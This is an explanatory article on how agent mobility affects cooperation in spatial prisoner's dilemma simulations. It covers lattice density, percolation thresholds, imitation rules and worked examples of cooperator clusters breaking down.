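# Agent mobility and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma

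## What is the spatial prisoner's dilemma, and how do agents move in it?

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of computer models of cooperation. Agents occupy positions on a grid or a plane, play a game with whoever is near them, and copy neighbours who are doing better. Biologists, physicists and social scientists use these models to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each gain by exploiting the others. Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the best-known version in 1992, with agents that never moved. Later researchers let the agents move and found that the rate of movement can determine whether cooperation survives. Slow agents often cooperate and fast agents often defect, but this usual summary has important exceptions, and people use it to mean two different things.

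### The game and its payoffs

Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward, R. If both defect, each earns the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation, T, and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

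With the traditional values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives a higher payoff either way, but two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Agents in the spatial models are much simpler than human players. A cooperator currently plays "cooperate" against all its neighbours, and a defector currently plays "defect" against all of them. In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (2007), Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon gave their moving agents no memory. Such agents cannot punish a partner who cheated them or reward one who did not, so reciprocity cannot explain any cooperation that survives.

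Most of this literature uses the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 1, and both mutual defection and being exploited (S) pay 0. The only parameter is then the temptation T (written b in several papers), which lies between 1 and 2. Cooperating and defecting pay the same against a defector, so defection is no longer strictly better in every case. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, reports that Nowak and May found qualitatively the same behavior in the spatial game when S is slightly below zero. But Vainstein and Arenzon (2014), in *Spatial social dilemmas*, found that the outcome can change abruptly at exactly S = 0 if agents move after playing but before copying. Results for the weak game in that setting may therefore not carry over to the strict one.

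### Why defection wins when everyone mixes

The benchmark for all these models is the well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone and position does not matter. Suppose a fraction x of the population cooperates. In the weak game the average earnings per encounter are:

- for a cooperator, x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x
- for a defector, x × T + (1 − x) × 0 = Tx

Since T is greater than 1, defectors earn more than cooperators whenever x is above zero. At T = 1.4, with half the population cooperating, a defector averages 0.7 and a cooperator 0.5.

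Predicting how cooperation changes over time requires a rule for how strategies spread. The standard choice is the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to its earnings advantage. The fraction of cooperators, x, then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(x − Tx), which equals −(T − 1)x²(1 − x). This rate is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the fraction of cooperators falls towards zero. Szabó and Fáth derive the same outcome for a noisy copying rule in which agents sometimes adopt the worse strategy, and it does not depend on how many partners each agent meets.

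In a well-mixed population where agents imitate each other's strategies, cooperation dies out whenever T is above 1. Any cooperation that a spatial model sustains is therefore due to which agents interact with each other.

### The lattice, density and the percolation threshold

The simplest way to restrict who meets whom is to put the agents on a square lattice, a grid in which each site has four nearest neighbours. Some models also count the four diagonal sites, for eight neighbours in all. Programmers usually join the left edge of the grid to the right and the top to the bottom, so no agent sits at a border. A typical lattice has 100 × 100 sites.

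Agents can move only if some sites are empty. The density ρ is the fraction of occupied sites, so a 100 × 100 lattice with ρ = 0.7 has 7,000 agents and 3,000 empty sites. In the weak game, an agent earns nothing from an empty neighbouring site or a defecting neighbour. Unlike defectors, empty sites have no strategy to copy, so they block the spread of strategies.

When agents don't move, how far a strategy can spread depends on whether the occupied sites connect. Agents scattered at random at low density form small separate groups, but above a density of about 0.593, one connected cluster spans the whole lattice. This value is the percolation threshold for a square lattice with four neighbours (with eight neighbours it is about 0.41). Below the threshold, the outcome in each isolated group depends on the mix of cooperators and defectors it started with, as Vainstein and Arenzon point out.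 Defectors cannot reach other groups unless agents move, which is one reason why the static and moving models can differ so sharply at low density.

### One round of the simulation

A run normally starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random. In the first version that Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon study, a round goes as follows.

1. Every agent plays the game once with each of its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. With four neighbours a cooperator can earn between 0 and 4, and a defector between 0 and 4T.
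2. Every agent compares its total with its neighbours' totals and may switch strategy. All agents do this at the same moment.
3. Every agent picks one of the four adjacent sites at random. If the site is empty, the agent steps into it with probability m.

Earnings then reset to zero and the next round starts. Biologists often call step 2 "offspring", since copying a neighbour is formally the same as dying and being replaced by that neighbour's descendant. Either way, the number of agents stays constant. The simulation runs until the share of cooperators stops drifting, and researchers average the results over many random starts (30 to 130 for Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon).

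Steps 2 and 3 can be swapped, which changes the results a good deal. Agents also don't have to update simultaneously. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025), agents are drawn at random, one at a time, and learn from experience what to do on each turn.

### Two ways of copying

Nowak and May used the copy-the-best rule. Each agent adopts the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned strictly more than it did, and otherwise keeps its own. The rule involves no randomness.

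Payoff-proportional imitation is gentler. Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players*, used a common form of it. Agent i picks one neighbour j at random. If j earned less or the same, nothing happens. If j earned more, i adopts j's strategy with probability

(Pⱼ − Pᵢ) / (T × the larger of kᵢ and kⱼ),

where P here stands for an agent's total earnings and k for its number of neighbours. The denominator is the most that the better-connected of the two could possibly earn, which keeps the probability at or below 1.

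The same agent can behave differently under the two rules. Suppose that, on a lattice with four neighbours and T = 1.4, a cooperator has earned 1, and its neighbours are a cooperator who earned 3 and three defectors who earned 2.8, 1.4 and 1.4. Under copy-the-best, the agent copies the top earner and remains a cooperator for certain. Under payoff-proportional imitation, it picks one of the four neighbours at random. If it picks the richest defector, it switches with probability 1.8/5.6, or about 32 per cent. Counting all three defectors, the chance that it switches to defection in this round is about 12 per cent, even though its most successful neighbour is a cooperator.

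The imitation rule affects how far one should trust general claims about space and cooperation. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) compares the two kinds of rule, starting from half cooperators, and finds that network structure has a significant effect on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only under copy-the-best. This probably doesn't hold universally, since Meloni and colleagues did get populations made up entirely of cooperators with the proportional rule, though only at low temptation. Still, a good part of the lattice evidence relies on copy-the-best, which is a rather special way of imitating.

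### What the mobility number measures

The parameter m is the probability that an attempted step into an empty site succeeds. It describes an agent's tendency to move, not its speed, because how far the agent travels also depends on whether it has empty sites to move into.

If agents were scattered at random, an adjacent site would be empty with probability 1 − ρ, and an agent would take about m(1 − ρ) steps per round. This gives 0.1 steps per round both for m = 1 at density 0.9 and for m = 0.2 at density 0.5, so populations with very different values of m can be equally mobile in practice. On a full lattice, nobody moves whatever m is. The estimate is rough because agents form clusters, which leaves more free space in some places than others. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon report that they know of no general formula for the effective movement, and their preliminary results suggested that it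 is not a simple function of m and ρ.

Agents also step in random directions, without seeking cooperators or fleeing defectors, so much of their movement cancels out. A hundred steps carry a random walker only about ten sites from its start. At 0.1 steps per round, that takes a thousand rounds, giving the agent a thousand chances to change strategy. Vainstein and Arenzon describe this in terms of two time scales, one for copying and one for moving. When movement is very slow compared with copying, the population behaves almost as if it were fixed in place, though zero movement itself can be a special case. When movement is very fast and there is room for it, the population approaches the well-mixed case. The order of moving and copying matters most when the two happen at similar rates.

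Models on a plane give agents an actual speed. In the model of Meloni and colleagues, every agent travels a distance v in a new random direction at each time step, then plays with everyone within a distance of 1. The density ρ is the number of agents per unit area, so an agent has πρ neighbours on average, or about four at the density of 1.3 that they used most. Agents do not block one another, so they always cover the full distance. There is also no upper limit on v, whereas a lattice agent in the model above moves at most one site per round, even at m = 1. Even a fast lattice agent therefore moves only a short distance per round, and values of m and v are not directly comparable.

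### What Nowak and May found

In 1992 Nowak and May placed an unconditional cooperator or defector on every site of a square lattice. In most of their work, each agent played its eight neighbours and itself. All agents then simultaneously copied the strategy of the highest scorer among those players. Cooperators survived indefinitely by forming clusters, where they earned enough from one another to hold out against the defectors at the edge.

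The effect has limits, and a recent repetition makes them easy to see. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, ran the weak game 1,000 times at each value of T on a full 100 × 100 lattice with eight neighbours and no self-play, for 100 time steps per run. At T = 1.60 about 43 per cent of the agents were cooperators at the end. At T = 1.65 the figure was 21 per cent, and just above T = 5/3 it was about 0.02 per cent. In a well-mixed population cooperation would be dying out at all three values. (Playing against oneself helps cooperators, who earn an extra 1 from it, so in Nowak and May's own set-up cooperation lasts to higher temptations.)

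Agents do not move in the models described so far. Movement scatters clusters and pushes the population towards mixing, but it can also carry cooperation to new places. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon therefore called it naive to expect movement to undo the effect of clustering. Part of the later debate is over which tendency is stronger.

### Two meanings of "slow agents cooperate"

Mangold and colleagues summarise one result as "slower agents tend to cooperate, while faster ones lean toward defection". Taken alone, this could be a claim about populations or about individuals.

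As a claim about populations, the link between mobility and cooperation means that a population ends up with many cooperators if everyone moves slowly and few if everyone moves fast. To test this, one runs the simulation with different values of the mobility that all agents share and compares the final shares of cooperators. The model of Meloni and colleagues suits this test because all its agents have the same speed. So does the lattice model of Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, who state that in it "all rules are equally mobile". Neither model has separate slow and fast types of agent, so neither can show that cooperators are by nature the ones who stay put.

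Applied to individuals, the claim means that within a single population, those who stay put are mostly cooperators and those who move are mostly defectors. Testing this requires agents that can differ in how much they move, and the evidence is a correlation between strategy and movement within one run. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon cite such a model, published by the biologist Jacob Koella in 2000, in which dispersal and altruism evolve together and the population splits into altruists who disperse little and egoists who disperse widely.

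The 2025 study's summary sentence is ambiguous because the study has evidence of both kinds. All agents share one mobility parameter, the probability that an attempted move succeeds, and cooperation depends strongly on its value. In context, the summary sentence refers to this effect. But each agent also learns whether to attempt a move or copy its best neighbour. Mangold and colleagues compared maps of strategies with maps of actions and found that agents choosing to move were typically defectors, while those choosing to copy tended to form cooperative clusters.

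Neither claim implies the other, and the individual one needs particular care about cause and effect. Defectors may move more because roaming brings them new cooperators to exploit. The causation could also run the other way, since Vainstein and Arenzon observed that a cooperator that drifts off the edge of its cluster tends to become a defector. Even when m is identical for all agents, a cooperator inside a cluster will travel less than an equally mobile defector in open space because it has few empty sites to move into.

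## Why can cooperators survive when nobody moves?

Cooperators in Nowak and May's model cannot avoid defectors or punish them, yet they last. Under the copy-the-best rule one can work out why by hand. Take the weak game on a full square lattice with four neighbours and no self-play. At T = 1.4, the possible earnings in a round are:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
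| A cooperator earns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A defector earns | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

A defector earns at least as much as a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours. But cooperators in a cluster usually have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors outside it. If a cooperator has n₁ cooperating neighbours and a defector has n₀, the cooperator earns n₁ and the defector earns n₀T, so the defector earns more when T > n₁/n₀.

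Each agent copies the highest earner among all its neighbours, so a cooperator who earns less than the defector next to it will keep cooperating if a cooperator on its other side earns more than that defector.

### How a cluster grows

At T = 1.4, a long, flat edge between cooperators and defectors moves one row into the defectors' side each round. A cooperator on the edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector facing it has one and earns 1.4. The defector's best-paid neighbour is therefore the cooperator, so the defector switches to cooperation.

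A cluster of cooperators needs a minimum size to grow. A lone cooperator earns nothing and two side by side earn 1 each, so they immediately switch to defection when neighboring defectors earn 1.4. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 2. Eight defectors border the block, each touching one cooperator and earning 1.4, and all eight switch to cooperation. The cluster grows from 4 agents to 12, and to 20 a round later. Vainstein and Arenzon (2014) identify this block as the smallest cluster able to grow. In their runs from random starts, smaller and thinner clusters vanish within the first few rounds.

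On a diagonal edge, by contrast, cooperators and defectors each have two cooperating neighbours, so a cooperator earns 2 and a defector earns 2.8. The defector has no reason to switch. The cooperator would switch if it compared itself only with its defecting neighbours, but the cooperators behind it have four cooperating neighbours and earn 4, so it keeps cooperating and the edge does not move.

Cooperators gain ground on flat edges and hold it on diagonal ones. They don't take over the whole lattice because a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 4.2, more than any cooperator can. As clusters grow towards each other, the defectors caught between them have cooperators on several sides and earn much more. A single defector inside a cluster earns 5.6, so its four neighbours copy it. Each of those four then has three cooperating neighbours and earns 4.2, so defection spreads again.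 Clusters keep growing and breaking up, and the population settles into a mixture in which many agents are still changing strategy.

### Why cooperation drops at T = 4/3

Changing the temptation T affects the outcome only when it changes which agents earn more than others. With four neighbours and T between 1 and 2, the ranking of earnings changes only at T = 4/3 and T = 3/2. Any T between 4/3 and 3/2 therefore gives the same results as T = 1.4, apart from chance differences in the starting positions.

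At T = 4/3, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns exactly 4, the same as a cooperator deep inside a cluster. At T = 1.3, that defector earns only 3.9. A lone defector still converts its four neighbours, but the spread stops there because every cooperator bordering the five defectors has a neighbour earning 4. Defectors survive in small patches and thin lines, and cooperators remain the majority. Above 4/3, the patches can expand.

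The change is abrupt in simulations. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein set R = 3, S = 0 and P = 0.5, which moves the break to about T = 3.83. They placed a block of nine cooperators on a 40 × 40 lattice of defectors. At T = 3.5 the block grew until cooperators were a stable majority. At T = 3.9 it kept growing and splitting without settling down, and cooperators were on average a minority.

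The second break, at T = 3/2, comes when a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns more than a cooperator on a flat edge (2T > 3). Defectors can then hold the corners and notches in a border that cooperators would otherwise fill in. Schweitzer and colleagues found that cooperators survive beyond this point only in small clusters. The values 4/3 and 3/2 also appear in research on how many cooperators a population must start with before they form one giant cluster. In *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Rong and Wang (2015) found that the transition to a giant cluster on the square lattice belongs to one mathematical class for T below 4/3 and to another for T between 3/2 and 2.

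### Eight neighbours, and what survives at high temptation

With eight neighbours, a cooperator on a flat edge has five cooperating neighbours and the defector facing it has three. Cooperators advance only while 3T < 5, so the critical value of T is 5/3. At that value, the share of cooperators in Segovia-Martin's simulations fell to about 0.02 per cent.

Some cooperators survive above T = 5/3 because a flat edge that stops advancing does not retreat straight away. Szabó and Fáth note that rectangular blocks of at least three by three agents can last up to T = 8/3. In a three-by-three block, the central cooperator earns 8, and the others all neighbour it and copy it, even the corner cooperators, which earn only 3. Segovia-Martin found that these rectangles were the only stable clusters left above 5/3. A cooperator share of 0.02 per cent is two cooperators per run on average, and each block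 needs at least nine, so there was at most one block in every four or five runs.

Segovia-Martin also ran the game on a random network of 10,000 agents with eight neighbours each, to test whether the lattice itself matters and not just the small number of neighbours. There, an agent's neighbours are seldom neighbours of each other, so compact clusters cannot form. Cooperation stayed near 92 per cent only up to T = 1.10 and was down to 19 per cent at T = 1.45, while on the lattice it stayed high until about T = 1.55. At high temptation, the few surviving clusters in the random network were mostly stars, in which a central cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours. The outer agents earn only 1 each but keep cooperating because the centre earns 8. In both networks, the last surviving cooperators depend on a neighbouring cooperator with a very high payoff.

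### What happens when some sites are empty

In *Disordered environments in spatial games*, Vainstein and Arenzon (2001) asked whether cooperation could withstand the gaps found in real habitats. They removed agents at random from a 100 × 100 lattice, where each site had four neighbours, and left the vacated sites empty for the whole run. Half of the remaining agents started as cooperators, and they averaged the results over 100 samples.

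The effect of empty sites depended on the temptation to defect, T. Below T = 4/3, cooperators did best on a full lattice. Above 3/2, defectors had the advantage in most encounters, so cooperators did better with fewer encounters. Between these values, cooperation peaked at a density of about 0.95. The share of cooperators there was about 54 per cent, almost 40 per cent higher than the full lattice's implied share of roughly 39 per cent. The share fell sharply just above 0.95 and also declined at lower densities. For immobile agents at T = 1.4, Vainstein and colleagues give 52 per cent at density 0.9 and only 20 per cent at 0.7.

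A few empty sites help cooperators survive because they stop the moving fronts between strategies, an effect known as pinning. At T = 1.4, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 4.2 and can convert cooperators who have a neighbour earning 4. If one of those three sites is empty, the defector earns only 2.8 and cannot convert them. Szabó and Fáth compare empty sites to "sterile defectors" because they take up space at the edge of a cluster as defectors do, but never multiply.

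Vainstein and Arenzon supported this explanation by measuring how many agents never changed strategy during a run. Below a density of 0.95, a constant fraction of agents never switched. Most of these belonged to the large connected cluster, so they had neighbours. Above 0.95, every agent in that cluster eventually switched. The number of agents changing strategy at any moment also jumped at this density.

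But pinning also preserves the starting mix of cooperators and defectors. At densities up to almost 0.95, the final share of cooperators depended on the initial share. When more than about 54 per cent of agents started as cooperators, cooperation no longer peaked at a density of 0.95 but increased as the lattice became emptier. The peak is therefore partly a result of starting with half cooperators and half defectors.

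### Groups that nobody can reach

At very low density most agents have no neighbours. They never play or copy anyone, so the half that started as cooperators remain cooperators. When two agents have only each other as neighbours, two cooperators earn 1 each and never change, but a cooperator paired with a defector earns nothing while the defector earns T, so the cooperator copies the defector. Only a quarter of pairs start with two cooperators, so 25 per cent of the agents in pairs end up as cooperators, compared with 50 per cent of the agents who are alone. This is why cooperation first falls as density rises from zero, and why, in the 2001 simulations, it fell at the same rate for every T.

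These cooperators survive only because they happened to start without a defector among them and none can reach them, so their survival should not be counted as cooperation succeeding. This protection ends once agents move.

Cooperators can take over larger isolated groups, at least under some copying rules. In *Anomalous behavior of Replicator dynamics for the Prisoner's Dilemma on diluted lattices*, Leivas, Fernandes and Vainstein (2024) tracked such groups on a 512 × 512 lattice, using a noisy rule in which agents sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less. At T = 1.01, cooperators ended up in control of 34 per cent of isolated groups with 3 to 100 agents and 98 per cent of those with more than 100. At T = 1.06, the figures were 17 and 26 per cent. Defectors tend to take over small groups before cooperators can form a cluster, while large groups give some cooperators room to recover.

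### The best density depends on how agents copy

The temptations in that last experiment are tiny compared with 1.4 because payoff-proportional imitation makes a diagonal edge harder for cooperators to hold. Each cooperator compares itself with one random neighbour instead of all four. At T = 1.4, a cooperator on the edge has a one-in-two chance of picking a defector, and then switches with probability (2.8 − 2)/5.6, or about 14 per cent. It therefore has a 7 per cent chance of defecting each round, even though its cooperating neighbours earn 4. The defectors opposite never switch, so the cooperators gradually lose territory.

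The imitation rule also affects the shape of cluster borders, and cooperators do best along flat ones. According to *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), clusters grow rapidly with mostly flat edges under copy-the-best, and much more slowly, with rougher edges, under a proportional rule.

The copying rule also affects which density is best. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, argued that the peak at high density under copy-the-best was a side effect of a rule with no randomness, which leaves the population stuck in whatever frozen pattern it reaches first. They used noisy copying instead. An agent compares itself with one neighbour, and the chance that it takes over the neighbour's strategy is

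1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/K)),

where Δ is how much more the neighbour earned and K is the amount of noise. With K = 0.1, an agent copies a neighbour who earned 0.1 less about 27 per cent of the time, but almost never copies one who earned 1 less.

With this rule, cooperation peaked at an intermediate density on all four lattices tested. When T was close to the value at which cooperators die out, the best density was slightly above the percolation threshold. At that density, the agents are connected well enough for cooperation to spread, but each cooperator has few neighbours who could exploit it. Clusters of cooperators are broken up by gaps at lower densities and by defectors at higher ones. The best density is above the threshold because only some of the agents cooperate, and the cooperators themselves have to form a connected cluster.

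Wang and colleagues list the threshold of the square lattice as 0.5, but that is the value for removing links between agents. The value for removing agents is about 0.59, which they use correctly in a companion paper, *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation* (2012). In that paper, groups of agents contribute to a common pool, and the best density for cooperation was about 0.62. When agents could copy others further away, which lowers the threshold, the best density also fell. This is stronger evidence that the threshold determines the best density than the match on a single lattice.

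They also replaced imitation with a rule under which each agent switched strategy if doing so would earn it more, assuming that its neighbours kept theirs. The peak disappeared, and in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation declined as density rose. Connections between agents therefore help cooperators only if successful strategies can spread along them.

### An exception, and what explains it

Leivas and colleagues (*Physical Review E*, 2025) found that not every copying rule with some randomness gives the expected peak near the percolation threshold. Noisy copying did, but for the replicator rule, the payoff-proportional imitation described earlier, the best density was about 0.85 at every temptation they tried.

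Under the replicator rule, unlike noisy copying, agents never copy someone who earned less. Suppose a defector has one cooperating neighbour, and that neighbour also has only one cooperating neighbour. The defector earns T and the cooperator earns 1. Since T is greater than 1, the defector will never copy the cooperator, however many times they play. Empty sites make this arrangement common because they leave agents with fewer neighbours. Although the rule is random, these defectors behave as if it were not, and they block the spread of cooperation around them. At density 0.75, for temptations from 1.01 to 1.05, at least 20 per cent of agents never changed strategy under the replicator rule, whereas almost all did with noisy copying.

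Leivas and colleagues then tried to unfreeze the population in three ways:

- They switched to noisy copying for between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the run and then switched back. Below a density of 0.85, the population did not return to its earlier state, and a new peak appeared near the percolation threshold. Above 0.85 it did return, unless one strategy had died out in the meantime.
- They let agents play against themselves, which gives each cooperator an extra 1 and lets it out-earn the blocking defectors. The peak moved to near the threshold.
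- They gave agents who had not switched an 8 per cent chance of switching anyway, with the same result.

Since three quite different changes had the same effect, the explanation looks solid. The best densities for immobile agents with four neighbours are then:

| Copying rule | Can an agent copy someone who earned less? | Best density |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-the-best, T between 4/3 and 3/2 | No | about 0.95 |
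| Replicator rule | No | about 0.85 |
| Noisy copying | Yes | close to 0.59 when cooperators are near extinction, higher at lower T |

No single density is best for cooperation, and the percolation threshold predicts the best density well only when agents imitate one another and sometimes make mistakes. Mangold and colleagues found that immobile agents who learn without information about their neighbours cooperate more when the lattice is emptier. The position of the gaps may also matter, but these studies all scatter them at random. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) cites a model of the snowdrift game, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. In that model, clumped gaps helped cooperators only when the temptation to defect was high.

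Random movement can have some of the same effects as mistakes. Vainstein and Arenzon (2014) point out that it keeps a population that follows the copy-the-best rule from getting stuck in a poor arrangement.

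## How can moving defectors destroy a cluster of cooperators?

Random movement can get a population out of a poor arrangement, but it also breaks up the clusters that let cooperators survive. Wandering defectors reach clusters that were out of their range (intrusion). Cooperators drift off the edges of their clusters (evaporation). Because agents keep changing neighbours, each agent's neighbourhood comes to resemble a random sample of the population, in which defectors earn more than cooperators (mixing).

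Small cases worked by hand explain much of how intrusion and evaporation happen. The cases below use the weak game with T = 1.4, four neighbours and the copy-the-best rule. Agents play, copy and then move. Each cluster sits in otherwise empty space, and to keep the sums simple, no agent moves after the defector arrives.

### A pair falls, but a block holds

An isolated pair of cooperators lasts for ever if nobody can move. If agents can move, a wandering defector may stop next to one of the pair. It touches only that one, because no site on a square lattice is next to both. The defector earns 1.4 and its neighbour earns 1, so the neighbour switches to defection. In the next round, the new defector earns 1.4 from the remaining cooperator, who earns nothing and switches too. All three agents are then defectors and earn zero.

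A two-by-two block of cooperators converts the same defector, because each member earns 2 and the defector still earns only 1.4. Adding more defectors would not change this, since no site outside the block touches two of its members.

A lone defector beats a pair of cooperators whenever the temptation T is above 1, and a block of cooperators beats the defector whenever T is below 2. Both outcomes therefore hold across the whole range of the weak prisoner's dilemma.

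In simulations at low density, cooperators mostly form pairs and other tiny groups. Vainstein and colleagues found that isolated groups of cooperators survived at low density without movement, but that any movement wiped out cooperation when agents copied before moving. Sicardi, Fort and colleagues (2008), in *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation*, found the same when they varied the sucker's payoff S, which the weak game fixes at 0. With 30 per cent of sites occupied and every step into an empty site succeeding (m = 1), cooperators survived only when S was above 0.7. When S is that high, an exploited cooperator earns almost as much as one whose partner cooperates, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

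### How a block loses its protection

A block can also lose members when its own cooperators move away. Each cooperator in a two-by-two block has two empty sites next to it, so in any round it tries to step outward with probability 1/2 and leaves with probability m/2. At m = 0.1, each cooperator has a 5 per cent chance of leaving per round, and the chance that at least one of the four leaves is about 19 per cent, so the block stays whole for a little over five rounds on average.

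If one cooperator leaves the block, the other three form an L, in which the middle cooperator earns 2 and the two at the ends earn 1 each. The L is weaker than the block but survives most intruders. A defector that stops beside one of the ends, anywhere except in the gap, earns 1.4. The end cooperator earns less but keeps cooperating because the middle one earns 2, and the defector keeps defecting.

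In the gap, the defector touches the cooperators at both ends and earns 2.8. It would earn 4.2 if the cooperator that left were still next to the gap.

1. Both end cooperators compare the defector's 2.8 with the middle cooperator's 2 and switch to defection. The middle cooperator has seen no neighbour earn more than 1, so it continues to cooperate.
2. The middle cooperator now has two defecting neighbours and earns nothing, while they earn 1.4 each from it. It switches too.

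Intrusion alone leaves an intact block of cooperators larger than before, and most single intruders cannot harm a block that has lost one member. Together, the intrusion and the loss of a member destroy the block in two rounds.

Evaporation can also produce the intruding defector. A cooperator that has stepped off the block has no cooperating neighbours and earns nothing. If it meets a defector, the defector earns 1.4 from it, and the cooperator copies the defector's strategy. It is then a defector one step from the gap it left, and may well move back into it.

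### Why size and shape matter

Interior cooperators in a larger cluster have no empty site to move to, so the cluster loses members only from its edge. A square block of n × n cooperators in open space loses about n × m members per round, or a fraction m/n of the total. At m = 0.1, that is 5 per cent of a two-by-two block and 1 per cent of a ten-by-ten block.

Interior cooperators also help sustain cooperation at the edge. If a defector replaces a corner of a three-by-three block, it earns 2.8 as before, but its two cooperating neighbours are also next to the central cooperator, who earns 4, so they keep cooperating. If a defector instead replaces the middle cooperator on one side, it touches three cooperators and earns 4.2. All three switch to defection, and the rest of the block follows within two more rounds.

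Even a very large cluster is vulnerable at T = 1.4. When a cooperator leaves the middle of a long flat edge and a defector takes its place, the defector earns 4.2, more than the 4 that interior cooperators earn. The three cooperators next to the defector copy it, and the one behind it then has three cooperating neighbours, so defection spreads inward. Below T = 4/3 no cooperator would copy that defector, so a large cluster with straight sides can survive the occasional loss from its edge. Above that value, its survival depends on cooperators seldom leaving or defectors seldom being close enough to take their places.

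Movement can also enlarge a cluster, because a defector that stops against an unbroken flat edge switches to cooperation. Vainstein and Arenzon describe this as the basic way clusters grow when agents copy before moving. But movement brings defectors into gaps too, so whether it helps or harms the cluster overall depends on how often gaps open. Gaps open less often at high density, because many cooperators on the edge have no empty site to move to.

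Movement makes the edges of clusters more ragged. In simulations at T = 1.4 and m = 0.1, Vainstein and Arenzon saw clusters that were less compact than those of immobile agents. At a density of 0.7, the cooperators formed separate islands, while the defectors formed a connected network across the lattice. Cooperators are especially vulnerable at the start of a run, because most of them are still in small groups. Their numbers fall at first whatever the mobility, and whether they recover depends on how fast agents move and how full the lattice is.

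### Counting the encounters

Vainstein and Arenzon also checked which encounters decide the outcome. They set T = 1.4 and a very low mobility, m = 0.01, and counted how often each kind of meeting between a cooperator and a defector occurred. They identified three as the most important:

| Cooperator's cooperating neighbours | Defector's cooperating neighbours | Earnings (cooperator, defector) | Who switches |
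|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2, 1.4 | the defector |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2.8 | the cooperator |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1.4 | the cooperator |

A moving defector can encounter cooperators in three ways. It can stop beside an intact block, occupy a gap in the block, or meet a cooperator that has left its cluster.

Subtracting the second and third counts from the first gives a rough balance of gains and losses for cooperators, which crosses zero at a density of about 0.56. In the full simulations, cooperators died out below about 0.59, the percolation threshold. The two values are close, which is good evidence that intrusion and evaporation drive the losses, at least when movement is slow. Vainstein and Arenzon attribute the difference to the many rarer encounters that the count leaves out. They add that higher mobility speeds up evaporation, so cooperators need a denser lattice to survive, and that many other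 encounters then become important.

### Mixing

At T = 1.4, a cooperator out-earns a defector only if it has over 40 per cent more cooperating neighbours than the defector. Cooperators get this surplus in clusters but not in a well-mixed population.

Random movement gradually reduces the payoff advantage that cooperators get from clustering. An immobile agent on a full lattice plays the same four partners every round, whereas a moving agent keeps meeting new ones. Sicardi and colleagues describe this as an increase in the effective number of neighbours, towards the limit of random mixing.

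Biologists often describe the same idea as the chance of meeting a partner again, or "the shadow of the future". A high chance lets players with memory repay good and bad treatment. The agents on the lattice have no memory, but two cooperators who stay together still benefit because they keep earning from each other. Vainstein and colleagues add that movement makes a second meeting less likely for current neighbours but more likely for agents further apart, who would otherwise never have met.

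A population of random walkers is not necessarily equivalent to a round-robin tournament, where nobody meets twice until everybody has met once. Hižak (2021), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma among mobile agents performing 2D random walk*, simulated 50 unconditional defectors and 50 players of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at a first meeting and then repeats the partner's last move. In a round-robin tournament, the tit-for-tat players would need about 250 encounters each to catch up with the defectors in payoff. As random walkers they needed around 200, because they met defectors they already recognised before they had met all the others.

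We can learn little about space from this comparison, though. Hižak's formula treats every opponent as a random draw from the whole population, so agents who met at random would show the same advantage over the round-robin. Also, only players with memory can use this advantage.

### Rover, the defector that leaves before it is repaid

The idea that movement undermines cooperation is about as old as Nowak and May's lattice, but it came from models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation lasts because partners meet again and can respond to a defection. Ferrière and Michod (1996), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations*, give a version that clearly shows the role of movement.

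Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner a benefit b. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c each per round. A defector earns b from a tit-for-tat player that does not recognise it and nothing from one that does. If w is the probability that a player's next meeting is with the same partner, the defector earns (1 − w)b on average. A population of tit-for-tat players can resist rare defectors when b − c > (1 − w)b, or w > c/b. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, partners must meet again more than 20 per cent of the time. A defector that can move away after exploiting each partner brings w close to zero.

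In 1991 the biologists Lee Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson described a moving defector called Rover. In their model, tit-for-tat players stay put in many small patches. Defectors can move between players within a patch or leave for a new patch, but they earn nothing while travelling. If the journey is short enough, a defector benefits from staying for a certain time and then moving on.

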